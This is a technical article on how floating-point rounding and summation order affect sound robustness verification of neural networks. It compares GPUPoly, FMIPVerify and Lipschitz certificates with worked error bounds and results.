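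In a convolutional layer, each unit depends on only a small patch of the layer before it, so most coefficients are zero and GPUPoly can skip them. The paper reports proving robustness for a 34-layer residual network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. GPUPoly can't skip coefficients this way in dense layers, which may partly explain why Murray measured much longer times on much smaller networks. With its standard settings, GPUPoly took 104 to 631 milliseconds per input on his dense classifiers, which have between 1,024 and 4,096 hidden units.

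To account for the network's rounding, GPUPoly rounds each product to the nearest floating-point number, then uses the next floating-point number in each direction as the ends of a small interval. It adds these intervals with outward rounding. It includes no separate error term for the additions, and Murray explains why that can be sound. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a sum rounded in any direction is at least as large as the sum of the same or smaller terms rounded down. The network's partial sums therefore stay inside the computed intervals if it adds in the same format and order as the analysis. GPUPoly's developers claim that the certificate also covers every other summation order, but DeepPoly and DeepZ failed the hardest summation-order test of Szász and colleagues, which casts doubt on such claims.

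The outward step is one unit in the last place of the format that the analysis uses, so that format also determines which execution the certificate covers. GPUPoly certifies a float64 network when it runs in double precision and a float32 network when it runs in single precision. ERAN, the toolkit through which people normally run GPUPoly, always passes it float64 data, so a user who verifies a float32 network through ERAN gets a certificate for a float64 execution of the same weights.

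Switching the whole analysis to single precision fixes the mismatch but also makes the verifier's own outward rounding much coarser. Murray separated the two effects by keeping the analysis in float64 and replacing the outward step for a product p with

p ± (u|p| + v)

where u is the unit roundoff of the deployed format and v its smallest positive number. This charges float32 products correctly. However, the analysis now adds in float64, so its outward rounding no longer covers the larger errors of float32 additions. In the three-digit example, the same omission would stop the calculation one row early, at [1.9363, 2.0295]. Murray used the modified tool for comparison, as a version that is too generous to GPUPoly, and did not offer it as a sound float32 verifier. A sound version would have to widen every addition as well.

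### Why the error grows with depth and width

Back-substitution is precise because terms with opposite signs cancel. Rounding errors may not cancel, so the verifier has to add up their absolute values.

The toy network shows this. Its bound y ≥ −4 came from substituting h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = −x₁ − x₂ into −(h₁ + h₂)/2 − 4. The coefficient of x₁ is

(−½)(1) + (−½)(−1) = 0

If each of the two products may be off by a relative error of u, the coefficient changes from 0 to the interval [−u, u], and so does the coefficient of x₂. Both inputs can be as large as 2 in absolute value, so this layer lowers the bound by 4u, or about 2.4 × 10^-7 in float32. Rounding in the other products lowers it by similar amounts. These reductions don't matter when the property holds with a margin of 1, but a real network has many more units and layers that add to them.

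In general, let the row a hold the coefficients of one bound and the row e the most by which each coefficient may be off. Crossing a layer with weight matrix W changes them to

a′ = aW and e′ = (e + u|a|) |W|

if one ignores terms of order u². The formula for e′ contains a new charge for each product, u|a||W|, as well as the charges from layers already crossed, which the absolute weights now multiply. The verifier crosses the layers from output to input, but the effect is the same as in a forward calculation, where every layer adds its own rounding error and passes on the amplified error of the earlier ones.

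A rough estimate shows how quickly rounding error can grow. Suppose every layer has n active units and weights of size w with random signs. The coefficients then grow by a factor of about √n · w per layer, because terms of opposite sign partly cancel, while the possible errors grow by a factor of n · w. The error relative to the coefficient therefore grows by √n per layer. With 100 active units, seven layers multiply u by 10^7. The relative error is then about 0.6 in float32, which makes the coefficient almost meaningless, but only about 10^-9 in float64.

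Trained networks are less regular than this estimate assumes, and inactive ReLUs remove many terms. The estimate still fits the overall pattern in Murray's results. Accounting for rounding error changed none of GPUPoly's float64 results on five image classifiers, but in float32 it eliminated most of the certificates for three of them. The estimate is too pessimistic for his digit classifier, which has eight layers of 128 units and lost almost no certificates.

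Accounting for rounding error loosens plain interval bounds proportionally less, because they already ignore cancellation. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the first layer's intervals have radius |W| times 0.1, and rounding adds at most |W| times γ₇₈₄, leaving the bias aside. That is about 0.05% of the radius, and later layers multiply both quantities by the same absolute weights. However, the radius grows so fast that interval bounds are of little use on networks not trained for them. Methods that gain more from tracking relations between units also stand to lose more when each product carries its own error.

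### FMIPVerify

A verifier can also encode rounding errors in the MILP problem it gives to the solver. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a tool called FMIPVerify. The tool replaces floating-point operations with intervals of real numbers wide enough to contain the rounded results, then verifies the resulting abstract network over the real numbers with an exact MILP formulation.

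For the toy network's first unit, an encoding of this kind would replace the equation h₁ = x₁ + x₂ with two inequalities:

x₁ + x₂ − 4u ≤ h₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 4u

The ReLU constraints keep their form because ReLU doesn't round, but their limits, −4 and 4, have to widen slightly. Modelling the rounding adds no 0-or-1 variables, so it does not by itself add cases to search.

The MILP is exact for the abstract network, but the method is still incomplete for the network that runs. Suppose the property is y ≥ −4. The toy network satisfies it even in float32, because x₁ + x₂ is never more than 4, and 4 is representable, so the rounded sum can't be more than 4 either. The abstract network allows h₁ = 4 + 4u, which gives y = −4 − 4u and violates the property. A complete solver would therefore report a counterexample that no execution can reproduce. This happens because the intervals allow every error up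 to the limit, while the machine makes only one particular error for each input and order of operations.

Yang and colleagues report that FMIPVerify was significantly better than MIPVerify at verifying the robustness of floating-point ReLU networks. The abstract network includes all the behaviour of the exact one and more, so an ideal solver could never certify an input on the abstract network that it would reject on the exact one. The improvement therefore presumably comes from avoiding false verdicts.

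According to Murray, the experiments used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels (49 inputs instead of 784). He also reports that the networks were an order of magnitude smaller than his own, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters. MIPVerify had already handled full-size digit images in 2017, so these results do not show that the method scales.

The solver's own arithmetic is also a problem. SCIP's default feasibility tolerance is 10^-6, about four times the rounding term in the toy encoding (4u ≈ 2.4 × 10^-7). The solver may therefore violate a constraint by more than the rounding error that the constraint was meant to describe. Sound verification would need safe dual bounds or exact solving in addition to the rounding terms.

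### Adding the terms to branch and bound

The verifiers that handle the largest networks ignore the rounding error that occurs when the network runs. Murray lists αβ-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV as tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own computation. αβ-CROWN won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2024, and *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* describes αβ-CROWN's bounds as mathematically equivalent to DeepPoly's. PyRAT's sound mode and JET round their bounds outward, but they also model the network in exact arithmetic.

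Since the bounds are equivalent, DeepPoly's rounding terms should fit into a branch-and-bound verifier of the CROWN family. The verifier would need them in every bound it uses to discard a case or to decide that a ReLU is always active or always inactive, but not while it searches for good slopes and multipliers. Tracking e alongside a takes one extra matrix product per layer, so a pass with rounding terms would take roughly twice as much computation as one without, not counting any outward rounding.

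When a verifier splits on the sign of a ReLU's input, it has to use the computed value ĥ, not the exact value h. Rounding in a long dot product can make ĥ slightly negative when h is slightly positive, and the deployed network's ReLU then returns 0. A verifier that splits on h and assumes z = h in the positive case gets the ReLU's output wrong by up to E on such inputs. Splitting on ĥ avoids the problem because every execution falls into one of the two cases and ReLU itself adds no rounding error.

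The split then enters the bound through a multiplier. In the case ĥ ≥ 0, any β ≥ 0 gives

y ≥ y − βĥ ≥ y − β(w·z + b) − βE

The last term does not appear in exact arithmetic, where a large multiplier can weaken the bound only through the relation it multiplies. Here it also weakens the bound directly, by βE. The inequality holds for every β ≥ 0, so the verdict stays sound even if the optimiser ignores the new term. But the optimiser may then choose multipliers that make the bound much looser in the final pass, and including βE in the objective would prevent this. Relaxations that describe several ReLUs at once, such as those in the verifier MN-BaB, should work the same way, as long as they refer to computed values and use bounds that already include the rounding error.

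Branching cannot remove the rounding terms, though. Splits reduce the slack in the relaxation, but the rounding term E depends on the size of the units' values. For a region that contains a single input, E is still γ_{n+1} (|w|·|z| + |b|). Some splits help a little by fixing ReLUs as inactive, which removes their products from the next layer.

If the smallest margin in the region is positive but less than the accumulated rounding terms, the verifier can keep splitting without ever reaching a proof. For a fixed order of operations, it could in principle settle the question by running the network on every representable input, but a single pixel that ranges from 0.5 to 0.6 has about 1.7 million float32 values. In practice, the verifier needs a stopping rule, for instance to stop when all the ReLUs in a case have fixed signs and the bound is still negative by less than the rounding terms. It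 can also run the deployed network on the worst input it has found, but this settles the question only if that input is a counterexample.

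## Adding rounding error to Lipschitz certificates

A Lipschitz certificate requires one comparison per competing class, m_j(x) > L_j · ε, so a certifier can account for rounding in that comparison instead of at every product. Murray computes an upper limit on how far rounding can move the margin and subtracts it from the margin before comparing. It is hard to find a limit that holds at every input in the region and is small enough to keep most certificates valid.

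### Why a larger Lipschitz constant does not help

Rounding makes the output jump, so no useful L describes the network as executed. This rules out the simplest repair, which would be to increase L slightly.

A unit that computes x + 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in exact arithmetic, but not in float32. The first float32 number above 1 is 1 + 2^-23, so at x = 2^-24 the exact sum lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the tie rounds to 1. The next float32 input is 2^-24 + 2^-47, and its sum rounds up to 1 + 2^-23. The input moves by 2^-47 and the output by 2^-23, about 17 million times as far.

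If x can be any real number, the computed output jumps between points that are arbitrarily close together, so no Lipschitz constant exists. Float32 has only finitely many numbers, so a constant does exist for float32 inputs, but multiplying it by ε would give a number larger than any realistic margin. The jump is only about 10^-7, so it makes sense to keep L for the exact network and treat rounding as a fixed amount added to the output.

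The same problem affects DeepJ, a tool that computes Lipschitz constants for one region at a time. DeepJ can add DeepPoly's rounding terms, but Murray points out that this does not produce a sound check for the executed network, which has no Lipschitz constant to bound.

### The certificate in three inequalities

Let m be the exact margin over one competing class, and let m̂ be the difference between the two scores that the machine computes. The certifier knows m̂(x) and has to prove that m̂(x′) is positive for every x′ within ε of x. It can't compare the two computed margins directly, so it goes through the exact ones:

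m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L · ε

m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E_ctr

The top line crosses from the executed network to the exact one at x′, where E_ball limits the rounding error at any input in the region. The middle line is the ordinary Lipschitz bound. The bottom line crosses back at x, where E_ctr limits the rounding error at that one input. Together they give

m̂(x′) ≥ m̂(x) − L · ε − E_ctr − E_ball

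If the right-hand side is positive for every competing class, the executed network predicts the same class throughout the region. The verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues makes the same check with both error terms set to zero.

A network with a single layer and no biases shows how large the error terms are. Suppose it has 784 inputs and runs in float32. Each score is a dot product, and its error is at most γ₇₈₄ times the sum of its absolute products. For the margin between classes c and j, the two errors add up to at most

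γ₇₈₄ · ‖ |w_c| + |w_j| ‖ · ‖x‖

because the dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths. Let the norm of the absolute weights be 5 and the norm of the input 10. Since γ₇₈₄ is about 4.7 × 10^-5, the error is at most 0.0023. The same figure serves for x and x′ if one ignores the small difference between their norms.

Now suppose that the computed margin is 0.5 and L · ε is 0.4. The check gives

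0.5 − 0.4 − 0.0023 − 0.0023 ≈ 0.095

so the certificate stands. Rounding would cost the certificate only if the margin lay between 0.4 and about 0.4047. In float64, the two error terms together come to about 9 × 10^-12.

### How the error travels through the layers

In a deeper network, each layer receives inputs that already contain rounding errors. Let r_ℓ be an upper limit on the norm of layer ℓ's exact output, and D_ℓ a limit on the distance between its exact and computed outputs. At the input, D₀ = 0 and r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε. (For E_ctr, which concerns x alone, r₀ is just ‖x‖.) The certifier then computes, layer by layer,

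r_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖ r_(ℓ−1) + ‖b_ℓ‖

D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_(ℓ−1) + β_ℓ

with

α_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖ + γ_(n+1) ‖ |W_ℓ| ‖

β_ℓ = γ_(n+1) ‖ |W_ℓ| ‖ r_(ℓ−1) + u ‖b_ℓ‖

plus a negligible term for subnormal results. The norm of a matrix here is its spectral norm, and n is the number of inputs to the layer.

The formulas use one spectral norm for errors inherited from the previous layer and another for the layer's own rounding errors. An inherited error is a difference between two input vectors, and W_ℓ can stretch it by at most ‖W_ℓ‖, a norm in which positive and negative weights partly cancel. The layer's own rounding errors need not cancel, so their bound uses the norm of |W_ℓ|. That bound also depends on the size of the computed inputs, which is at most r_(ℓ−1) + D_(ℓ−1), so α_ℓ also contains a small |W_ℓ| term. The bias contributes only u‖b_ℓ‖ because Murray assumes the network adds it last. ReLU adds no rounding error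 and never increases a distance, so it changes neither formula.

The output layer follows the same pattern for each margin. The error inherited from earlier layers affects both scores, so it is multiplied mainly by ‖w_c − w_j‖, while the new rounding errors are multiplied by ‖ |w_c| + |w_j| ‖, as in the one-layer example.

In DeepPoly's analysis, by contrast, the absolute weights multiply every rounding error at each later layer. For a square layer of n units whose weights have size w and random signs, the spectral norm ‖W‖ is about 2√n · w, while ‖ |W| ‖, the same norm for the absolute weights, is about n · w. With 128 units, these are 22.6w and 128w. Seven such layers would enlarge an earlier rounding error about 185,000 times more under the absolute weights than under the spectral norm. Trained weights are less random, but the estimate indicates why a cruder method can lose fewer certificates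 to rounding.

An error from the first layer still grows with the product of all the later norms. The usual bound on L is a product of the same norms, so training that keeps L small also limits the growth of rounding errors.

### Checking for overflow along the way

The recurrence is valid only if nothing overflows. At each layer, the certifier takes the largest row norm of W_ℓ and multiplies it by r_(ℓ−1) + D_(ℓ−1). The result, S_ℓ, is at least as large as the sum of absolute products in any unit. The certifier then checks that

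S_ℓ (1 + γ_n) + max |b_ℓ| < F_max

where F_max is the largest finite number in the format. (The left-hand side also includes a negligible term for subnormal products.) A similar check covers the largest single product. Adding the bias needs no further allowance for rounding, because a sum below F_max can't round to anything above F_max, which is itself representable.

The overflow check at layer ℓ uses the error bound D_(ℓ−1), and D_ℓ is valid only if that check succeeded. The certifier therefore checks layer 1, computes D₁, uses D₁ to check layer 2, and so on. In the one-layer example, S is at most 5 × 10 = 50, far below float32's limit of about 3.4 × 10^38.

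Other researchers had already applied classical error analysis to neural networks. According to Murray, those analyses bound the rounding error at one given input and assume that nothing overflows, but a robustness certificate must bound the error and rule out overflow for every input in the region.

### Replacing worst cases with measurements

D_ℓ assumes that every operation makes the largest possible error in the worst possible direction. Someone who evaluates a float32 network before deployment can do better by running it on the same input in float64 and measuring how far apart the two results are. At the last hidden layer,

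‖z_exact(x) − z_32(x)‖ ≤ ‖z_64(x) − z_32(x)‖ + D_64(x)

Here z_32 and z_64 are the layer's outputs in float32 and float64, and D_64 is the worst-case rounding error bound for float64. D_64 is roughly 500 million times smaller than the float32 bound, so almost all of the total comes from the measured difference between z_32 and z_64.

Murray's hybrid mode puts this measured bound into E_ctr. It can't do the same for E_ball, because the region contains too many inputs to measure. His Measured-Radii mode, "measured mode" below, also replaces the limits r_ℓ, which are usually much too high because they assume that every layer stretches its input as far as its matrix allows. The new limit is the norm measured at x plus the most that a move of ε can change it. This limit is tighter and holds for the whole region, so it reduces E_ball too.

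### Bounding the spectral norms in float64

The certificate is sound only if no computed spectral norm is smaller than the true one. Tobler and colleagues compute the norms in exact rational arithmetic, which is slow for large matrices, partly because repeated exact multiplication produces ever longer numbers. Murray keeps rational arithmetic for the rest of the certifier but bounds the spectral norms in float64 with Gram iteration. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which converges superlinearly, so each step shrinks the remaining error by a larger factor than the step before.

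Gram iteration relies on the identity ‖X‖² = ‖XᵀX‖. In float64, the program obtains Y = XᵀX + F instead, where F contains the rounding errors. Hence

‖X‖² ≤ ‖Y‖ + ‖F‖, with ‖F‖ ≤ γ_p ‖X‖_F²

apart from another negligible subnormal term. Here p is the number of rows of X, and ‖X‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm and is easy to compute with a guaranteed upper bound.

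The program repeats the multiplication, 12 times in most of the experiments, and bounds the norm of the last matrix by its Frobenius norm. It then works backwards to the original matrix, at each step adding the limit on ‖F‖ and taking a square root, rounded up. The corrections are small because γ is about 3.4 × 10^-13 in float64 for dot products of 3,072 terms. To prevent overflow, the program rescales the matrix at each step and restores the factor when working backwards. If a result still overflows, the program does not issue a certificate.

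For the CIFAR-10 model, computing all the norms this way took 19.5 seconds, against tens of hours in exact arithmetic.

### Results in float32

Murray tested the method on six dense ReLU classifiers. Three are the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 models of Tobler and colleagues. He trained two more on handwritten characters from EMNIST, with 62 and 47 classes, and one on HIGGS, a particle-physics data set with 28 measurements per event. All six were trained with the method of Leino and colleagues.

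The certifier certified 95.74% of MNIST test images in real arithmetic, 95.50% in the standard float32 mode and 95.65% in measured mode. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding rates were 46.12%, 18.90% and 32.95%. The next table gives the five image models' verified robust accuracy, which excludes certified images that the network misclassifies.

| Model | Real arithmetic | Standard | Hybrid | Measured |
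|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.28% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 78.94% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 25.57% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 74.97% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 69.74% | 70.06% |

In float64, every mode certified the same inputs as real arithmetic. Each input took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop processor, not counting the time to compute the norms.

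The certifier also rejected every false certificate that Murray collected in his earlier search, including those in float64. The theorem implies this result, so the experiment mainly tests the program.

To isolate the effect of width, Murray trained HIGGS networks with five hidden layers of 128 to 1,024 units. In real arithmetic, the certified rate stayed near 82.5%. The standard mode lost 0.42 percentage points at the smallest width and 5.93 at the largest, a 14-fold increase for layers 8 times as wide. The measured mode recovered 77% to 83% of that loss, leaving at most 1.4 points. Computing the norms took 2.8 seconds for the narrowest network and 192 seconds for the widest, about four times as long for each doubling of width. At that rate, layers of 8,192 units would need around three and a half hours. That is tolerable for a calculation that runs once, and the growing loss of certificates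 is a more serious obstacle to scaling.

### Why CIFAR-10 loses so many certificates

Murray concludes that the task determines how much verified robust accuracy a model loses. Network size does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the 62-class EMNIST model has the same hidden layers and lost less than one percentage point in standard mode.

The formulas suggest how. The certificate fails when the rounding terms are large compared with L · ε. The rounding error from the first layer and the change caused by moving the input both pass through the same later layers, so their ratio is roughly

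γ_(n+1) · (‖ |W₁| ‖ / ‖W₁‖) · (‖x‖ / ε)

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs instead of MNIST's 784, which makes γ about four times as large. Their norms are also larger. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a uniformly grey colour photograph has a norm of about 28, while a digit with a tenth of its pixels white has a norm of about 9. ε is also smaller, at 0.141 instead of 0.3. If the ratio of the two weight norms is the same for both models, rounding matters about 26 times as much for CIFAR-10. This estimate is crude, but the difference is similar in an earlier version of Murray's paper, where accounting for rounding raised the required margin by 4% on average for MNIST and by 109% for CIFAR-10.

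Few CIFAR-10 images have a margin twice as large as L · ε, partly because L is too high. Murray ran standard adversarial attacks on all 10,000 test images and found a differently classified input within the certified distance for 3,342 of them. So up to 66.58% could be robust, but the certifier confirmed only 46.12% even in real arithmetic.

A tighter Lipschitz constant would help, and the theorem allows one because L only has to be valid within the region. But a certifier would have to recompute this local constant for every input, which could make the method much slower. The tighter constant would also reduce only L · ε, not the rounding terms.

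### Models with enlarged rounding errors

The certifier certifies nothing on the three models that Murray altered to enlarge their rounding errors, which is the desired behaviour. E_ctr and E_ball must be at least as large as any rounding error that can occur, and for these models they are too large for the certifier to issue any certificate.

The certifier must refuse to certify the images with a known contradiction. Many of the other images may be robust, but a norm-based bound can't be used to distinguish those from the ones that aren't. An untrusted supplier who makes rounding errors larger can therefore cause the certifier to reject robust inputs, but not to accept false certificates.

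### Comparison with GPUPoly

GPUPoly, which runs the DeepPoly analysis, is the closest competitor. The table compares verified robust accuracy on the same five models. "Products only" is the modified version described earlier, which accounts for float32 rounding in products but not in additions. "Single precision" is GPUPoly's own float32 setting.

| Model | Lipschitz, measured mode | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, products only | GPUPoly, single precision |
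|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly verifies 41.26% of images in real arithmetic, compared with 35.95% for the Lipschitz method, because it gets tighter bounds by following individual units. Accounting for rounding error cuts GPUPoly's share by over nine tenths and the Lipschitz method's by less than a quarter. Murray attributes this difference to how errors compound in the two methods. He explains that GPUPoly attaches an error to every product in its analysis, while his method adds one error to the final margin.

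The two methods proved different properties. GPUPoly limits the change in each pixel, while the Lipschitz certificate limits the Euclidean distance. Murray divided his ε by the square root of the number of inputs, so GPUPoly's box fits inside his region. This made GPUPoly's task easier, and the modified version's incomplete accounting gave it a further advantage.

The choice of networks, on the other hand, favored the Lipschitz method, because all five models were trained to have tight Lipschitz bounds and none was trained for DeepPoly's bounds. This may explain much of the gap on Fashion MNIST, where GPUPoly verified only 49.43% of the images even without accounting for rounding. A fairer measure is the share of its own real-arithmetic result that each method keeps after accounting for rounding. The Lipschitz method kept a larger share on all five models, though on MNIST it kept 99.9% and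 GPUPoly kept 99.6%.

The comparison also does not make the Lipschitz method a good choice for proofs that limit the change in each pixel. On MNIST, its certificate covers a change of only 0.0107 in every pixel at once. That is about a tenth of the distance at which Tjeng and colleagues used an exact verifier to determine whether their network was robust on every digit image. Murray suggests replacing the spectral norms with norms suited to per-pixel limits but has not yet done so.

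The Lipschitz certifier has a clearer advantage in speed. Even in its slowest mode on a laptop, it was 11 to 26 times as fast as the modified GPUPoly, which took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU. This comparison includes the time to compute the norms, averaged over the test set.

### What the proofs cover

Murray mechanised the theory in Rocq, including the recurrence, the overflow check, the final certificate, the use of float64 measurements and the Gram iteration. The proofs build on LAProof, a library of verified error bounds for linear algebra. They assume that the spectral norm exists and has nine standard properties, such as the triangle inequality. Murray used AI systems to develop the proofs, then audited the definitions and main theorem statements himself. Because Rocq checks the proofs, an error is more likely to be in a statement that misdescribes real networks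 than in a proof.

The certifier itself has no such check. It is a Python program, also written with AI assistance, and no proof connects it to the Rocq theory. Murray compared its real-arithmetic part with the output of the verified certifier, but had no verified program to compare the rounding terms against. Tobler and colleagues found bugs in an earlier Lipschitz certifier, which is a reason to take this gap seriously.

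The theory also assumes that the network runs with rounding to nearest and, in the theory's mechanised form, with subnormal numbers. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces subnormal results with zero in float32 and float64 and offers no supported way to prevent this, so he ran his experiments on other software. He also worked out larger error constants that hold whether subnormal results are kept or replaced with zero. For a 784-term dot product in float32, the added error is below 2 × 10^-35, which is negligible in practice. The Rocq proofs do not yet include this extension.

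Both the certifier and the experiments cover only dense networks whose activations do not round. Convolutions with zero padding are linear, so the existing theorems probably cover them if the certifier has sound bounds on their spectral norms. Sigmoid, tanh, residual connections and separate batch normalisation (a rescaling of a layer's values) all introduce rounding that the theory does not yet cover, and Murray expects each to need one additional term. Fused operations and hardware-specific code are harder to cover because their arithmetic may not follow the standard model.

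The largest network in these experiments, the widest HIGGS model, has about 4.2 million parameters, far fewer than the billion reached by Lipschitz certification in real arithmetic.

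## When the order of summation is unknown

Murray's error terms hold for any summation order, because the γ_n bound depends only on the number of roundings. A verifier that relies on interval arithmetic alone lacks this guarantee, because it adds the terms of each dot product in its own order and the deployed network may use another. Parallel hardware makes a mismatch likely, because a GPU splits a long sum into pieces, adds each piece separately and combines the results. The software may also choose a different number of pieces from one run to the next.

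### One sum, two results

The float64 sum of 2^53, 1 and 1 depends on the order of addition. Float64 numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart, and 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. If the computer adds the ones to 2^53 one at a time, both are lost to rounding and the result is 2^53. If it adds the ones together first, it gets 2 and then the exact result, 2^53 + 2.

As in the earlier float32 example, the outward-rounded interval also depends on the order:

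| Order | Float64 result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

The second interval does not contain the result of summing in the first order, and a verifier that added the ones first would have no indication of a problem.

Szász and colleagues state the general situation in three propositions. Let s be the exact sum of the terms x₁, …, x_n. For an order T, let fl_T(x) be the sum that a computer gets in that order, and I_T(x) the interval that outward rounding gives in the same order. Then:

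- s ∈ I_T(x) for every order T.
- fl_T(x) ∈ I_T(x) for every order T.
- fl_T′(x) ∉ I_T(x) for some terms x and some pair of orders T and T′.

The first claim implies that interval verifiers are theoretically sound. The second implies that they are practically sound if the deployed order of summation is known and they follow it. GPUPoly's treatment of additions relies on this second claim. The sum above proves the third.

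Sorting the terms first might seem to help, if some sorted order always gave an interval wide enough for the others. Szász and colleagues rule this out with counterexamples. Four float64 numbers are enough to show the problem:

2^52 + 1, 2^52 + 1, 2^52 and −2^52

The exact sum of 2^52 + 1, 2^52 + 1, 2^52 and −2^52 is 2^53 + 2. Adding them from largest to smallest or from smallest to largest requires no rounding, so both intervals are the single point 2^53 + 2. But a computer that starts by adding 2^52 + 1 and 2^52 gets 2^53 + 1, which rounds to 2^53. It rounds down again when it adds the other 2^52 + 1, and after subtracting 2^52 it ends at 2^53, which is outside both intervals.

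### Searching for the extreme order

If the order is unknown, a verifier needs the smallest and largest results that any order can give. Swapping the two operands of a floating-point addition doesn't change the result, so only the grouping matters. Three terms can be grouped in 3 ways, four in 15, and twenty in about 8 × 10^21.

*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang et al., 2026) formally defines this set of orders. An order for n terms is a list of n − 1 pairs, each identifying two entries to replace with their rounded sum. Choosing one such list for every n turns a set of weights into a single function. Like the network theories of VNN-LIB 2.0, this function describes only one execution. It uses the same order for all sums of the same length.

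A verifier can find the largest possible result without trying every grouping, because increasing an operand never decreases a rounded sum. The largest result for a set of terms can therefore be computed from the largest results for its parts. For each way to split the set in two, the verifier adds the largest results for the two parts, and it keeps the maximum of these sums. Working up from small sets to large ones, it needs about 1.7 billion additions for twenty terms, which is feasible, but more than 10^373 for the 784 pixels of a digit image.

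Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the extreme order is NP-hard, in which case no algorithm could do it efficiently for all inputs unless P = NP. They draw on a related theorem by Kao and Wang (2000), in *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors*. Kao and Wang treat an order as a tree with the terms as its leaves and the partial sums I₁, …, I_(n−1) as its internal nodes. If one ignores products of several rounding errors, the error of the sum is at most

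u (|I₁| + … + |I_(n−1)|)

They proved that finding the tree with the smallest such bound is NP-hard when some terms are positive and others negative, as is usually the case in a network's dot products.

The theorem makes the conjecture plausible but does not prove it. Kao and Wang looked for the order with the smallest error bound, whereas a verifier needs the order with the largest actual error. They also show that a hard problem can be solved approximately and quickly. Once the n terms are sorted, their algorithm takes time proportional to n and finds an order whose error bound is at most 2(⌈log₂(n − 1)⌉ + 1) times the minimum, or 22 times for 1,000 terms. That helps someone who can choose the order in which the network adds. A verifier would need a similar result for the maximum error, though an upper limit would be enough because any upper limit is sound.

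### Bounds that cover every order

The γ_n bound is an upper limit of this kind. A plain sum has no products to round, so n − 1 replaces n, as in *TAO* (2025), and the error is at most

γ_(n−1) (|x₁| + … + |x_n|)

For 2^53, 1 and 1, γ₂ is slightly more than 2^-52 and the terms add up to 2^53 + 2, so the bound allows an error of slightly more than 2. The permitted results run from just below 2^53 to just above 2^53 + 4, which covers both results in the table. Adding the ones to 2^53 one at a time produces an error of 2, so the bound could barely be any smaller.

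For most sums, the bound is much too large. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes adding eight float64 numbers (1, 10^-2, 10^-5, 10^-10 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is 0, but the additions gave 102 different results, the furthest about 8.3 × 10^-17 from 0. The bound allows an error of 1.6 × 10^-15, about 19 times as large. The random orders may have missed the worst case, but the gap is typical of sums in which positive and negative terms cancel.

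The bound can easily be tightened somewhat. No exact partial sum can exceed the larger of P and N in magnitude, where P is the total of the positive terms and N is the total size of the negative ones. The original bound allows every partial sum to be as large as P + N. Ignoring products of rounding errors again, the error is therefore at most (n − 1) · u · max(P, N). This takes no more computation, but it reduces the bound by at most half.

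Knowing something about the order allows a larger improvement. *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (2022) relates the error to the height h of the addition tree, the largest number of additions that any term goes through. Counting roundings as before then gives γ_h instead of γ_(n−1). Suppose a GPU splits 100 terms into five pieces of 20, adds each piece from left to right and then adds the five results in turn. No term goes through more than 19 + 4 = 23 additions, so γ₂₃ replaces γ₉₉.

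For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, a balanced tree has height 12, which reduces the factor for the additions from about 3,071u to 12u, or about 256-fold. Murray lost more than half of his CIFAR-10 certificates to rounding terms nearly proportional to γ, so a guaranteed limit on the tree's height could recover most of them. The deployment environment could still change the order of summation from run to run within that limit, but someone would have to establish the limit for the software and hardware in use.

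*Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* also gives bounds that treat rounding errors as random. With high probability, the error grows with √h instead of h, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. These bounds predict typical errors well, but they can't support a proof about every execution, because rounding is not random and a supplier who chooses the weights can make the errors add up.

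### FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic

Szász's group at the University of Szeged has announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that are meant to handle unknown orders. They appear in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026), a set of slides dated 11 February 2026. The names suggest that the first uses interval bound propagation and the second uses symbolic bounds like those of DeepPoly. According to the slides, both contain a new algorithm that accounts for floating-point addition not being associative, and a paper was in preparation.

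Szász also claims that the approach is "uniquely capable" of bounding the numerical errors behind the group's earlier test networks. Every existing verifier the group tried on those networks had failed at least one test. The slides do not describe the algorithm or give running times or the number of inputs certified, so readers cannot tell whether its bounds are tighter than γ_n. "Uniquely" presumably means in comparison with the verifiers in those tests, since Murray's error terms also cover every order.

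### Fixing the order in deployment

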